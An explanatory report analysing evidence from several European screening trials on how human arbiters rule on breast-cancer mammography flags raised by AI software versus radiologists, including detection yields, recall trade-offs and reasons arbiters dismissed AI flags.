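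Kelly and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, favours AI in its count of cancers. It could model which cancers would reach arbitration or assessment, but not what arbiters would decide. Its estimate that AI would raise detection by 17.7 percent therefore assumes that arbiters never dismiss a cancer.

Marinovich and colleagues tested a range of assumptions about the 20,120 Western Australian disagreements that no arbiter had settled. They assigned recalls at random in 1,000 simulations and varied how well the simulated arbiters recalled cancers and dismissed false alarms. Even arbiters who recalled every cancer would have raised detection only from 6.97 to 7.30 cancers per 1,000 screens, or about 36 more cancers in the group of 108,970.

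Less capable arbiters could lose that gain entirely. Even if they recalled every disputed screen-detected cancer, they would have to recall at least 63 percent of the disputed interval cancers to have a better than 95 percent chance of beating the existing programme. If they recalled only 80 percent of the disputed screen-detected cancers, they would have to recall 91 percent of the disputed interval cancers. The programme's overall recall rate would rise if they recalled more than 6.5 percent of the women without cancer whose cases were disputed.

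The Norwegian tomosynthesis review suggests that 63 percent is a demanding target. Its reviewers saw obvious or subtle signs of the cancer in 14 (52 percent) of the 27 interval cancer cases where the AI had marked the image, even though they knew where to look. This comparison is only a rough guide because the two studies used different imaging and different patients. Researchers can also ask people for a verdict instead of assuming one. The NHS readers who arbitrated for Warren and colleagues dismissed some AI flags that had correctly pointed to cancer.

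## Who is right when only one of them flags a case

In a few programmes, the AI has flagged cases during live screening and arbiters have ruled on them, so nobody had to guess what they would decide. The women they recalled had tests, and the results show how often cancer is found when only the AI or only a human flags a case.

### Three readers in Stockholm

The most detailed evidence comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Between April 2021 and June 2022, two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women, each without seeing the others' verdicts. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The hospital's 11 breast radiologists, who had a median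 of 17 years' experience, did both the initial readings and the consensus discussions, and the pair discussing a case had not necessarily read it before. Because all three readers judged virtually every mammogram, the researchers could identify the cases that only one of them had flagged.

The first readings were blind, but the arbiters saw the AI's score for the whole examination, as well as its outline of and score for each suspicious area. They also had the woman's medical history and knew when two colleagues had judged the mammogram normal. Dembrower and colleagues think that knowing their colleagues' verdict "nudged" arbiters towards dismissing AI-only flags. If so, the trial underestimates how many cancers the AI can find.

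A second analysis of the trial appeared in the journal *Radiology* in 2025, and AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* summarises it. It covered 54,991 of the women and sorted the flagged cases by who had flagged them:

| Who flagged the case | Flags | Recalls | Cancers | Share recalled | PPV of recall | Yield per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 | 19 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 1.0% |
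| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 | 9 | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 | 9 | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 | 61 | 38.6% | 25.0% | 9.7% |
| All three | 484 | 400 | 137 | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28.3% |

### Two ways to score a lone flag

About 22 percent of the women recalled because only the AI had flagged them had cancer, compared with 3.4 percent of those recalled because only one radiologist had. On this measure, the positive predictive value (PPV) of recall, the AI looks more than six times as reliable as a lone radiologist.

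Yield per flag shows a much smaller difference. About 1.0 percent of AI-only flags led to a cancer diagnosis, against 0.5 percent of flags from one radiologist. The two measures are linked by the share of flags that the arbiters upheld:

yield per flag = share recalled × PPV of recall

AI only: 0.046 × 0.221 = 0.010

One radiologist only: 0.142 × 0.034 = 0.005

The arbiters were about three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist alone as a woman flagged only by the AI. Whether they distrusted the AI or found the signs fainter, they were more selective with its flags, which raised its PPV. AI-only flags led to recall about a third as often but had a PPV 6.5 times as high, so they yielded roughly twice as many cancers per flag.

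Even the twofold difference is uncertain, because it is based on 19 cancers against 9. If the two kinds of flag were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large more than one time in twenty. The comparison also leaves out the cases that both radiologists flagged and the AI passed. Including those, the radiologists flagged 2,487 cases that the AI passed, which led to 623 recalls and 18 cancers (0.7 percent of the flagged cases). That is about as many cancers as the 19 that the AI flagged and both radiologists passed.

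In the full trial, the AI alone flagged 246 of the 269 cancers counted, nearly as many as the 250 that the two radiologists flagged together. Pairing the AI with the first radiologist would have found 261 cancers with 1,556 recalls, compared with 1,629 recalls for the two radiologists.

The AI had outlined the right place in all 19 cancers that only it flagged, so it had not flagged them by chance. But nobody knows how many cancers were among the 1,800 AI-only flags that the arbiters dismissed. If 1 percent of those women had cancer, the yield of AI-only flags would almost double. Dembrower and colleagues planned a 23-month follow-up to look for such cases, but the 2025 analysis did not include it.

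For comparison, the cancer rate among all the women screened was 0.43 percent. When one radiologist flagged a woman but the other radiologist and the AI did not, her chance of a cancer diagnosis was 0.48 percent, close to the average. When only the AI flagged a woman, her risk was about twice the average, even though two experienced radiologists had seen nothing suspicious.

### Similar tests in Germany and Hungary

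The third-reader study by Lehnen and colleagues allows the same comparison with a different AI. Two radiologists and the AI each read the mammograms of 15,356 women at one German screening unit, and the arbiters could see the AI's results. The following figures for cases flagged only by the AI or only by radiologists come from subtracting the study's published totals from one another. The AI alone flagged 861 cases, which led to 149 recalls and 10 detected cancers. One or both radiologists flagged another 1,041 cases that the AI did not, which led to 414 recalls and 13 detected cancers.

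Flags raised only by the AI and flags raised only by humans led to a cancer diagnosis almost equally often, about 1.2 percent of the time. The AI again looks about twice as good by PPV of recall, at 6.7 percent against 3.1 percent, but only because the arbiters recalled 17 percent of the women flagged by the AI alone and 40 percent of those flagged only by humans.

The cancers that only the AI flagged may have been less dangerous than those that only humans flagged, though their numbers were similar. Nine of the 10 cancers that only the AI flagged were invasive, and all nine were hormone-sensitive, a type that tends to grow slowly. Four of the 13 that only humans flagged were triple-negative, an aggressive type that lacks the targets of several important drugs. Lehnen and colleagues caution that these numbers are small and that other research does not support the pattern. If the pattern did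 hold, missing a cancer that only humans flagged would on average do more harm than missing one that only the AI flagged.

Earlier evidence comes from the Hungarian clinics where Ng and colleagues added an AI after ordinary double reading. An extra arbiter reviewed the cases it flagged, with the suspicious areas marked on the images. In an extended pilot in 2021, which covered 9,112 women, the AI flagged 1,024 cases that double reading had cleared. Arbiters recalled 22 of the women, and 13 had cancer. In routine use from July 2022 to January 2023, the AI flagged 1,186 such cases among 15,953 women. Arbiters recalled 48 of the women, and 11 had cancer.

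Between the pilot and routine use, the PPV of these extra recalls fell from 59 to 23 percent. The larger change was in how often the arbiters recalled flagged women, which rose from 2.1 to 4.0 percent. The share of flagged women found to have cancer fell only from 1.3 to 0.9 percent, a drop small enough to be chance. The PPV alone could therefore have given the false impression that the AI had become much less accurate. During the pilot, three arbiters had reviewed every case before one of them made the final decision, whereas in routine use each arbiter decided alone.

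Using the Hungarian data, Ng and colleagues calculated that a stricter threshold would have reduced the AI's flags over the two periods from 2,210 to 731, while still identifying 21 of the 24 extra cancers. The share of flags that were cancers would have risen from 1.1 to 2.9 percent. Whoever sets the threshold therefore partly determines how often an AI is right when it alone flags a case.

The rollout cannot show whether the AI was more reliable than the humans, because nobody reviewed human-only flags in the same way. Follow-up lasted only two to nine months, so it provides little evidence about the flags that arbiters dismissed. Ng also worked for Kheiron, the company that made the AI. Even so, the yield is very close to those from Stockholm and the German unit. Across three AI products in three countries, about one in a hundred AI-only flags led to a cancer diagnosis.

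### Alerts on the most suspicious mammograms

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, had a far higher yield. In its AI group of 260,739 women, at least one of the two radiologists reading each woman's mammograms used AI software. The software labeled 59 percent of the mammograms normal and 1.5 percent highly suspicious, and left the remaining 39 percent unlabeled.

Radiologists received 2,233 alerts after calling a mammogram normal that the AI had rated highly suspicious. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one diagnosis for every eleven alerts shown.

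Disagreements in the other direction led to a cancer diagnosis far less often. Radiologists sent 8,032 cases that the AI had tagged as normal to consensus. The arbiters recalled 1,905 of these women. Extra imaging cleared nearly all of them, and only 82 needed a biopsy. Twenty had cancer, or about one for every 400 cases sent to consensus.

| Programme and type of flag | Share recalled | PPV of recall | Yield per flag |
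|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, AI only | 4.6% | 22.1% | 1.0% |
| Stockholm, humans only | 25.1% | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| Lehnen and colleagues, AI only | 17.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Lehnen and colleagues, humans only | 39.8% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Hungary, AI only | 3.2% | 34.3% | 1.1% |
| PRAIM, alert after a radiologist's normal verdict | 24.2% | 37.7% | 9.1% |
| PRAIM, human flag on a case the AI tagged normal | 23.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

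In PRAIM, about 24 percent of cases flagged only by the AI led to recall, as did about 24 percent of those flagged only by radiologists, so the AI's advantage is roughly 36-fold by both PPV and yield. This does not mean that the AI was 36 times as reliable as the radiologists.

The main problem with this comparison is that radiologists had to judge every mammogram, while the AI raised an alert or tagged a case as normal only when its score was very high or very low. Its alerts came from the most suspicious 1.5 percent of mammograms. In the same group of women, 12.4 percent of cases went to consensus, presumably including many that worried a radiologist only mildly. Radiologists would also have a better record if the study had counted only their most confident flags. The comparison also covers few of the cancers. Of the 1,679 found in the AI group, 1,455 came neither from an accepted alert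 nor from a case that the AI had tagged as normal.

An alert also did not always mean that only the AI had flagged the mammogram. One radiologist had passed it, but the other might have flagged it. Eisemann and colleagues' claim that the 204 cancers "would have been missed otherwise" is probably too strong. In Stockholm, the AI flagged 80 cancers that at least one radiologist had passed. The other radiologist had flagged 61 of them, so ordinary double reading would have sent those cases to consensus without the AI.

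Radiologists could also choose, case by case, whether to use the AI software, and they could see the "normal" tags in their worklist before opening a mammogram. Some read the tagged cases in the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the AI software at first could not enlarge all four images together. The usual program could not show alerts, so the 2,233 alerts come from a subset of suspicious mammograms that the radiologists had unintentionally selected.

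The tags may also have influenced which cases radiologists flagged. A radiologist who flags a mammogram despite a "normal" tag might have an unusually good reason, or might just be unusually cautious. The comparison group gives some indication of what happens with less influence from the AI, since neither radiologist used its software to report the case, though the AI still scored the mammograms in the background. Radiologists in this group sent 5,454 of the cases the AI rated normal to consensus, and 25 of those women (0.5 percent) had cancer. That yield was higher than in the AI group but still very low.

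The overall detection rate is better evidence that the alerts and tags helped. After adjusting for the radiologists' choices, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8 percent). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

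The estimate depends heavily on the adjustment, since the unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. In-situ disease, where overdiagnosis is the greatest concern, accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 and for 61 of the 204 cancers found after alerts. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and Eisemann and colleagues did not yet know how many of the women involved had cancer.

### What agreement adds

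When only a human or only the AI flags a case, the one that called it normal is usually right. Even after PRAIM's alerts, which came from the AI's highest scores, about ten in eleven cases had no confirmed cancer. At ordinary thresholds, about 99 in 100 had none. Arbiters still have to review these lone flags because a few are cancers that everyone else missed.

A second flag considerably changes the likelihood of cancer, and it matters whether the AI or a radiologist raised it. In Stockholm, the AI and one radiologist flagged 632 cases that the other radiologist had not, and 61 of those women had cancer. The two radiologists flagged 629 cases that the AI had not, and only 9 of those women had cancer. Yet the arbiters recalled 57 percent of the women flagged by the two radiologists alone and 39 percent of those flagged by the AI and one radiologist.

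The trial hospital, Capio S:t Göran, announced this result under the headline *10 gånger fler cancerfall hittas när AI har flaggat en mammografiundersökning* ("10 times more cancer cases found when AI has flagged a mammogram"). The tenfold difference is between PPVs of 25 percent and 2.5 percent, not in the number of cancers found. Adding the AI to the two radiologists raised that number by 9 percent, from 216 to 235.

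The tenfold figure also exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of agreement. The 629 cases that both radiologists flagged are, by definition, cases that the AI had passed. Their low yield therefore reflects the AI's normal verdict as well as any weakness in the radiologists' agreement. A fairer comparison takes every case on which two given readers agreed, whatever the third one decided:

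Both radiologists: (9 + 137) ÷ (629 + 484) = 146 ÷ 1,113 = 13 percent

AI and one radiologist, averaged over the two radiologists: (61 ÷ 2 + 137) ÷ (632 ÷ 2 + 484) = 167.5 ÷ 800 = 21 percent

Cancer was about 1.6 times as likely when a radiologist and the AI both flagged a case as when two radiologists did. The gap is large only when the third reader disagrees, but those are also the cases in which arbiters most need to know whose agreement to trust.

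Part of the advantage comes from the AI flagging more of the cancers than the average radiologist did (217 against 181). The rest comes from the AI and a radiologist sharing fewer false alarms than the two radiologists did. The two radiologists raised 967 false alarms about the same women, while the AI and a radiologist shared about 630 on average, even though the AI raised more in total (about 2,790, against about 2,180 for the average radiologist). In an interview with Capio S:t Göran, Dembrower explains this by saying that radiologists tend to agree with one another because they see the same things. A second radiologist often repeats the first one's mistake, so the second flag adds less evidence than it seems to.

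The German third-reader study found a similarly high yield when the AI and at least one radiologist both flagged a case. There were 362 such cases, and 92 of the women had cancer, about one in four.

Agreement between the AI and the radiologist can indicate a woman's future risk even after tests have cleared her. *Mammography Study Shows Elevated Future Breast Cancer Risk* (Hall, 2025) reports on 82,899 Korean women followed for a median of 5.3 years. Researchers ran a newer version of the Stockholm AI on the women's old mammograms and compared its verdicts with the radiologists'. Compared with women whom both had passed, women whom both had flagged were more than 4.5 times as likely to develop breast cancer within five years. The risk was 2.3 times as high after a flag from the AI alone and 15 percent higher after a flag from the radiologist alone.

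The figures for women flagged only by the AI and women flagged only by a radiologist are hard to compare. Women flagged by a radiologist would normally have had further tests, which should have found most cancers already present. Nobody had acted on the AI-only flags, so some women in that group who later developed cancer may have had detectable tumours when the AI flagged them. But women flagged by both would also have had further tests, and 3.7 percent of them developed cancer within five years. The exact risks may not apply elsewhere, because the women were young for a screening population, with an average age of 43, and 87 percent had dense breasts, in which tumours are harder to see.

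## What arbiters do with a disputed case

Most cases flagged by only one reader are false alarms, so arbiters have to dismiss most of the cases they review and still catch the few cancers among them. They were doing this long before AI was introduced, because human readers also disagree with each other. Their record on those disputes provides a baseline for comparing how they treat an AI's flags.

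### When two humans disagree

The largest record comes from Norway. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) followed 487,118 women for two years after screening. Two radiologists independently scored each mammogram from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious), and the case went to consensus if either gave it a 2 or higher.

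The radiologists disagreed about 7.4 percent of the women. Arbiters decided not to recall three-quarters of them and recalled 8,810, of whom 697 had cancer. Those 697 accounted for 23.0 percent of all cancers found at screening, and each had looked normal to one of the two radiologists.

The arbiters also missed some cancers. Of the 27,008 women whose disputed cases they dismissed, 340 (1.3 percent) were diagnosed with cancer within two years, either between screens (an interval cancer) or at the next screen. Arbiters had dismissed 117 of the programme's 911 interval cancers (12.8 percent), including 20 that both radiologists had flagged.

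Not all of these dismissals were mistakes. About 0.55 percent of the women whom both radiologists had passed were also later diagnosed with cancer, and at that rate the 27,008 women would have had about 150 cancers anyway. Some tumours also appeared in a different place from the spot that had worried the radiologist. The study cites an earlier Norwegian review of women who were recalled, cleared and then diagnosed before their next screen. Only 43 percent of them had been recalled for the finding that turned out to be cancer.

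British audits are much smaller but show similar results for arbiters. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) covers 5,635 disputes that went to a third reader in Coventry. The third readers recalled 27 percent of the women (25 percent in Norway), and 8.4 percent of those recalled had cancer (7.9 percent in Norway). The share of cancers on which readers disagreed varies more. *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) found that readers at King's College Hospital in London had disagreed on only 57 of 670 screen-detected cancers (8.5 percent). Norwegian radiologists send even "probably benign" findings to consensus, which may explain part of the difference.

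*Does arbitration work?* (Williams, Deane and colleagues, 2021) reports what happened to 829 women in Shrewsbury whose disputed cases arbiters had dismissed. Thirteen later had cancer in the breast that had been in dispute, 11 found at the next screen and two between screens. When the unit reviewed the old images, it found no sign of the two cancers found between screens and minimal signs of one of the other 11. Williams and colleagues conclude that dismissal was correct in the vast majority of cases. That is fair, though such reviews rely on what people can see.

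Arbiters also disagree with other arbiters. In *Arbitration of round masses*, Wharton, Taylor and Cooke (2013) gave the same 36 cases to six pairs of readers who normally arbitrated together at a centre in Guildford. One pair recalled 39 percent of the women and another 81 percent. All six pairs agreed on only a third of the cases, so for some women the outcome depended on which pair was working on the weekday their mammogram reached arbitration. Arbiters probably differ less on most disputes, since round masses are notoriously ambiguous and the centre chose them because its pairs seemed to differ on them.

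### The same job with an AI as second reader

The reader study by Warren and colleagues is the best evidence on how arbiters handle an AI's flags, because real arbiters judged thousands of cases whose outcomes were already known. All 45,602 women were in both arms of the study, a human arm with the two original readers and an AI arm in which the AI replaced the second reader. Pairs drawn from 22 arbiters decided 8,732 cases, 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. The researchers had the human disputes arbitrated again instead of using the historical decisions, so that the same people judged both arms under the same conditions.

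The pairs worked through batches of ten cases on clinical workstations, outside working hours. They first looked at the current mammogram and any previous one. Then they saw the first reader's notes and, in the AI arm, the AI's boxes around suspicious areas. They decided together whether to recall the woman, and drew their own box around anything they wanted to investigate. Only one of the 22 had used AI before. Their training was a ten-minute video and 100 example cases with the answers, followed by a short pilot.

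Over 39 months, 723 of the women were diagnosed with cancer: 352 at the original screen, 136 before the next screen and 235 at that next screen. In the following table, "before arbitration" counts a woman as flagged if either reader flagged her.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, screen-detected cancers | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
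| Sensitivity, interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity, next-round cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 473 women with cancer and the human arm 403, a difference of 70. After arbitration, the difference was 9 (356 against 347), which could easily be chance. Arbitration removed nearly all of the AI's gain in early detection, but it also removed almost three-quarters of the false alarms in the AI arm, leaving slightly fewer than in the human arm.

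The 100 percent in the human arm is true by definition, because only cancers that the original process found count as screen-detected. The drop to 92.6 percent means that new arbiters, given much the same evidence, dismissed 26 cancers that the original process had caught. In the AI arm they dismissed 24. So arbiters are inconsistent enough to dismiss some findable cancers whether the second reader is a human or an AI, and the AI did not make this worse.

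Arbitration affected the detection of cancers that the original readers had missed. The AI had flagged 105 of the 371 women with interval or next-round cancers, and arbiters overruled it on 80 of them (28 interval and 52 next-round), or 76 percent. They also overruled it on 2,307 of the 3,124 cancer-free women it had flagged, or 74 percent. For the women whose cancers the readers had missed, arbitration was therefore no better than dismissing about three in four of the AI's flags at random.

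Arbiters overruled the AI on only 13 of the roughly 330 screen-detected cancers it had flagged. They were very good at recognising the kind of cancer that human readers had already recognised. Warren and colleagues say that the readers "did a very good job" of improving specificity with a small loss of sensitivity, which is right for the cancers that screening already finds. But if AI is to help a programme find cancers earlier, arbiters must be able to tell correct flags from false ones on mammograms that humans tend to pass, and the London readers showed no sign of being able to do this.

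Overall, the arbiters recalled a similar share of disputed cases with the AI as without it. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, the study's figures imply that they recalled about 26 percent of women when two humans disagreed and 23 percent when a human and the AI disagreed. Both rates are close to the Norwegian and Coventry figures.

### False recalls avoided and cancers let go

Arbitration is only one possible policy. A programme could instead recall every woman whom either reader flags. Scaled to 1,000 women, the London results give the following:

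| Per 1,000 women | Healthy women recalled | Women with cancer recalled | Women with cancer not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans, recall on any flag | 86 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| Two humans, arbitration | 34 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| Human and AI, recall on any flag | 116 | 10.4 | 5.5 |
| Human and AI, arbitration | 31 | 7.8 | 8.0 |

When AI is the second reader, arbitration avoids about 85 false recalls but fails to recall 2.6 women with cancer. When both readers are human, it avoids about 50 false recalls but fails to recall 1.2 women with cancer. Arbitration therefore avoids about 33 false recalls for each woman with cancer it fails to recall when AI is the second reader, compared with about 42 when both readers are human.

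Whether this is a good trade depends on how the two kinds of harm compare. Call the harm of one false recall H, and the benefit of recalling a woman with cancer now, instead of waiting for the cancer to surface, B. Recall on any flag is the better policy if:

2.6 × B > 85 × H, or B > 33 × H

H includes days or weeks of worry, extra imaging and an appointment that another patient could have had. It would also include a biopsy for about four of the 33 healthy women, at the rates that Eisemann and colleagues reported in Germany.

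B is harder to estimate. Most of the cancers that the London arbiters did not recall were found within 39 months. In the AI arm, 61 of the 117 were found at the next screen and 32 between screens (the original process had already caught the other 24). So the benefit of recall is mostly that the same cancer is found up to three years sooner.

The Norwegian data give some idea of how much harm such a delay might do. When arbiters upheld a disputed flag and the woman had cancer, the typical invasive tumour measured 11 millimetres and had spread to the lymph nodes in 16 percent of cases. When arbiters dismissed the case and the cancer appeared at the next screen, the figures were 14 millimetres and 20 percent. When it appeared between screens, they were 20 millimetres and 42 percent. Delay doesn't explain all of this difference, because fast-growing tumours are the most likely to appear between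 screens. But the figures suggest that waiting until the next screen often does little harm, although delay could do great harm in the minority of dismissed cancers that grow quickly. English women would wait longer, because England screens every three years and Norway every two.

B also depends on whether the hospital would have found the cancer. In a large share of the cases where arbiters wrongly overruled the AI, the AI had marked the wrong place. If recalling those women would not have found their cancers, the number of false recalls per cancer found rises from 33 to about 50.

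Someone who regards a false recall as a couple of bad weeks, and a late diagnosis as a threat to life, could reasonably accept either rate of false recalls. If earlier recall saved the life of one in ten of these women, a hypothetical figure, a programme would save one life for every 330 to 500 false recalls. Someone else could reasonably object that screening programmes invite healthy people, most of whom gain nothing from it, and have a special duty not to frighten or harm them. They could add that some of the extra cancers would never have caused illness. A practical objection is that recall on any flag would raise recalls from 39 to 126 per 1,000 women, and a service with too few radiologists could not investigate three times as many women without making those with cancer wait longer.

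Arbitrating the AI's flags is the consistent choice, at least for programmes that already arbitrate disputes between humans. These programmes already forgo acting on one more cancer to avoid about 42 extra false recalls. If a programme thinks this is right, it has little reason to treat the AI's flags differently, since acting on them would mean between 33 and 50 extra false recalls for each additional cancer. However, AI increases the number of women affected, because roughly twice as many cancers are dismissed at arbitration.

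Both policies are also cruder than necessary. Warren and colleagues suggest extra imaging or earlier follow-up for some women, and the Norwegian study suggests screening women again after one year if arbiters dismiss their disputed cases. A repeat mammogram burdens a healthy woman less than a full recall, and it might reveal a tumour that has grown since the first.

### Why arbiters dismissed cancers that the AI had flagged

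The London arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, an account of the research by Xi and Golden (2026) of Google, says that the panels "mistakenly overruled the AI's correct recall decisions". The word "correct" is generous, because the AI had not marked the cancer in 36 (43 percent) of the 84 cases for which experts outside the arbitration had marked where it was or would later appear. If a panel dismissed such a case because it found something harmless inside the AI's box, it had judged the evidence in front of it properly.

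The other 48 cases are more troubling because the AI had marked a cancer in the right place. In 24 of them it had marked only the cancer, in 20 it had also marked other areas, and in 4 it had marked only one of the woman's multiple cancers. At most 13 of the 48 can have been screen-detected, so at least 35 were interval or next-round cancers, which human readers had originally missed. The AI had marked the right place in only about 57 such cancers altogether, so arbiters dismissed at least about 60 percent of them.

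Misplaced boxes may have contributed. The 93 cases averaged 1.27 of them, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer and 0.12 for women without. A pair of arbiters who have just rejected two misplaced boxes may well give less thought to a third. But the 1.27 average partly reflects the location problem, since any case in which the AI flagged a woman but missed her tumour must contain at least one misplaced box. Distraction also can't be the whole explanation, because 24 of the cases had no misplaced boxes.

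Earlier mammograms seem to have mattered more. The arbiters had them for 75.3 percent of the 93 women for whom the AI was wrongly overruled, compared with 50.5 percent of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. Where earlier images existed, readers said the images had changed their decision in 65.7 percent of the wrongly overruled cases (about 46 women) and 60.0 percent of all arbitrated cases in that arm. The arbiters knew that the AI does not use earlier images, so an unchanged feature gave them good grounds to overrule it. That reasoning fails for cancers that grow slowly or change too subtly to notice.

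This evidence is suggestive at best. It relies on readers' own accounts of their reasons, and the gap between 65.7 and 60.0 percent is small. Human readers also raise more false alarms for women at their first screen, who have no earlier images, and this lowers the share of arbitrated cases with earlier images whatever the arbiters do.

The AI also gave the arbiters no reasons for its marks. It drew boxes but did not indicate whether it had detected a mass or a calcification. The display omitted the score the AI computes for each box, so a mark that barely passed the threshold looked the same as one the system rated near-certain. When two humans disagree, the arbiters at least have a colleague's notes or a sketch of the suspicious area. The sketch or location was missing for some of the London cases too, but excluding those women did not change the main results. The arbiters were "very" or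 "somewhat" dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87 percent of the wrongly overruled cases, compared with 48 percent of all the cases they arbitrated in the AI arm.

In a survey after the study, 15 of the 21 readers who replied said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve said it marked too many calcifications, and twelve said it was unreliable when there were earlier images. Both complaints fit other research on false alarms from such systems. The readers understood the AI's general weaknesses fairly well, but this did not help them tell which individual flags were right.

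Xi and Golden call for research on "building trust among experts" and on making the AI's results easier to explain. Arbiters who only trusted the AI more would uphold more of its false flags as well as its correct ones, and 3,124 of the women it flagged were healthy. The recall rate would rise towards what it would be if any flag led to recall. Explanations, scores for each box and an AI that compares earlier images would help more if they helped arbiters tell correct flags from false ones. Warren and colleagues recommend all three, along with feedback to readers on how earlier cases turned out. Nobody has yet shown that any of these measures would have stopped arbiters from dismissing the 24 cancers that the AI marked perfectly.

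### Live arbitration in Aberdeen

The London readers knew that their decisions would not affect any patient, and few studies have examined the arbitration of AI flags in live screening. A randomised trial in Leeds aimed to measure how an AI's opinion influences arbiters. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *A prospective study to assess the impact and benefits* (2023), gives a completion date of August 2024 but lists no results. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England launched a far larger trial of AI in breast screening, with nearly 700,000 women, only in November 2026.

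In the GEMINI study, which de Vries and colleagues ran in Aberdeen in 2023, two people read each mammogram as usual and a third decided any dispute, all without seeing the AI's result. If they decided against recall but the AI had flagged the case, an extra panel of two or three senior readers reviewed it, with up to three areas outlined in each view. The panel was told to recall women with suspicious findings and also women with subtle changes that might point to cancer. A team member timed each review with a stopwatch.

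The AI raised 1,345 such flags among 10,889 women. The panel recalled 55 of the flagged women (4.1 percent), and 11 had cancer. One in five recalls found a cancer, which is close to the centre's usual rate. These 11 cancers were in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. Seven of the 11 were invasive, and three of the four in-situ cancers were high-grade.

| Time taken by the panel | Cases | Women recalled | Cancers |
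|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 (0.8%) | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 (5.3%) | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 (16.7%) | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 (31.3%) | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 (50.0%) | 0 |

The panel found three of the 11 cancers in 30 seconds or less, so its many very short reviews don't necessarily mean it was dismissing the AI's flags without proper consideration. Review time probably depended on how hard the case was, and most of the AI's flags were probably easy to resolve. De Vries and colleagues take the speed as evidence that senior readers were willing and able to overrule the AI. It is evidence that they were willing, but we can't judge whether they were able without knowing how many cancers were among the cases they dismissed quickly.

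The panel dismissed the other 1,290 cases, most often (53.6 percent) because comparison with earlier mammograms showed no notable change. In 30.2 percent the marked area had benign features, in 7.0 percent it was calcification in a blood vessel, and in 2.6 percent it was a surgical scar. In 1.6 percent the hospital had already investigated the same area and found no cancer. The panel saw no lesion at all in only 2.4 percent, about 31 cases.

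This last figure is relevant to Warren and colleagues' suggestion that arbiters may be unable to see why the AI recommends a recall. In Aberdeen, arbiters could nearly always see something in the marked area. They disagreed with the AI about what it meant, and more than half the time they had information that the AI lacked. An AI that compared earlier mammograms might not have flagged many of these cases. The dismissed cases that turn out to be cancers may differ from the other dismissed cases.

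Four of the 11 cancers had already been through routine arbitration. In each, the two original readers had disagreed and the third had decided against recall. The AI's flag sent the case to another panel, which recalled the woman. The Guildford and London studies found that arbiters are inconsistent, so a second panel might have found some of these cancers without the AI's flag. But it would be impractical to arbitrate every dismissed dispute twice, and the AI's flags were a way to choose which ones to reopen.

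In the German third-reader study by Lehnen and colleagues, the two original readers and a programme director decided together. They recalled 17 percent of the women whom only the AI had flagged, four times the Aberdeen rate. Cancer was found in 1.2 percent of the flagged women there and 0.8 percent in Aberdeen, a difference well within chance. The German panel's extra recalls therefore led to few additional cancer diagnoses, if any, though the two studies used different AI systems and populations.

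Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,290 dismissed flags in Aberdeen were right, because the three-year follow-up is not complete. The London study allows a rough guess. Of the women there whose AI flags arbiters dismissed, 3.4 percent were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, not counting cancers detected at screening. The same rate in Aberdeen would mean about 40 cancers, compared with about 10 among the same number of average women. The true number is probably lower than 40, because the Aberdeen AI flagged a larger share of women and so raised more weak flags. But even 20 would be nearly twice the 11 cancers that the panel caught.

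## How knowing that a flag came from AI changes the human verdict

A reviewer can dismiss an AI's verdict when it is correct, as the London arbiters did with most of the AI's flags on cancers that were diagnosed later, or accept it when it is wrong. Too much dismissal is called algorithm aversion, too much acceptance is called automation bias, and the two need opposite remedies. A 2024 statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, warns of both.

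### Distrust or fainter signs

The Stockholm arbiters recalled women flagged only by the AI about a third as often as women flagged by one radiologist alone. This could reflect distrust of the AI, but the trial's researchers, quoted by AuntMinnie, acknowledge that the AI-flagged mammograms may instead have contained signs "less obvious for a radiologist".

The arbiters would probably have found mammograms flagged only by the AI less suspicious than those flagged by one radiologist, even without knowing who had flagged them. Two radiologists had already seen nothing suspicious in the AI-only cases, and the arbiters came from the same group of radiologists. The high PPV of the AI-only recalls fits either this explanation or an effect of knowing that the flag came from AI.

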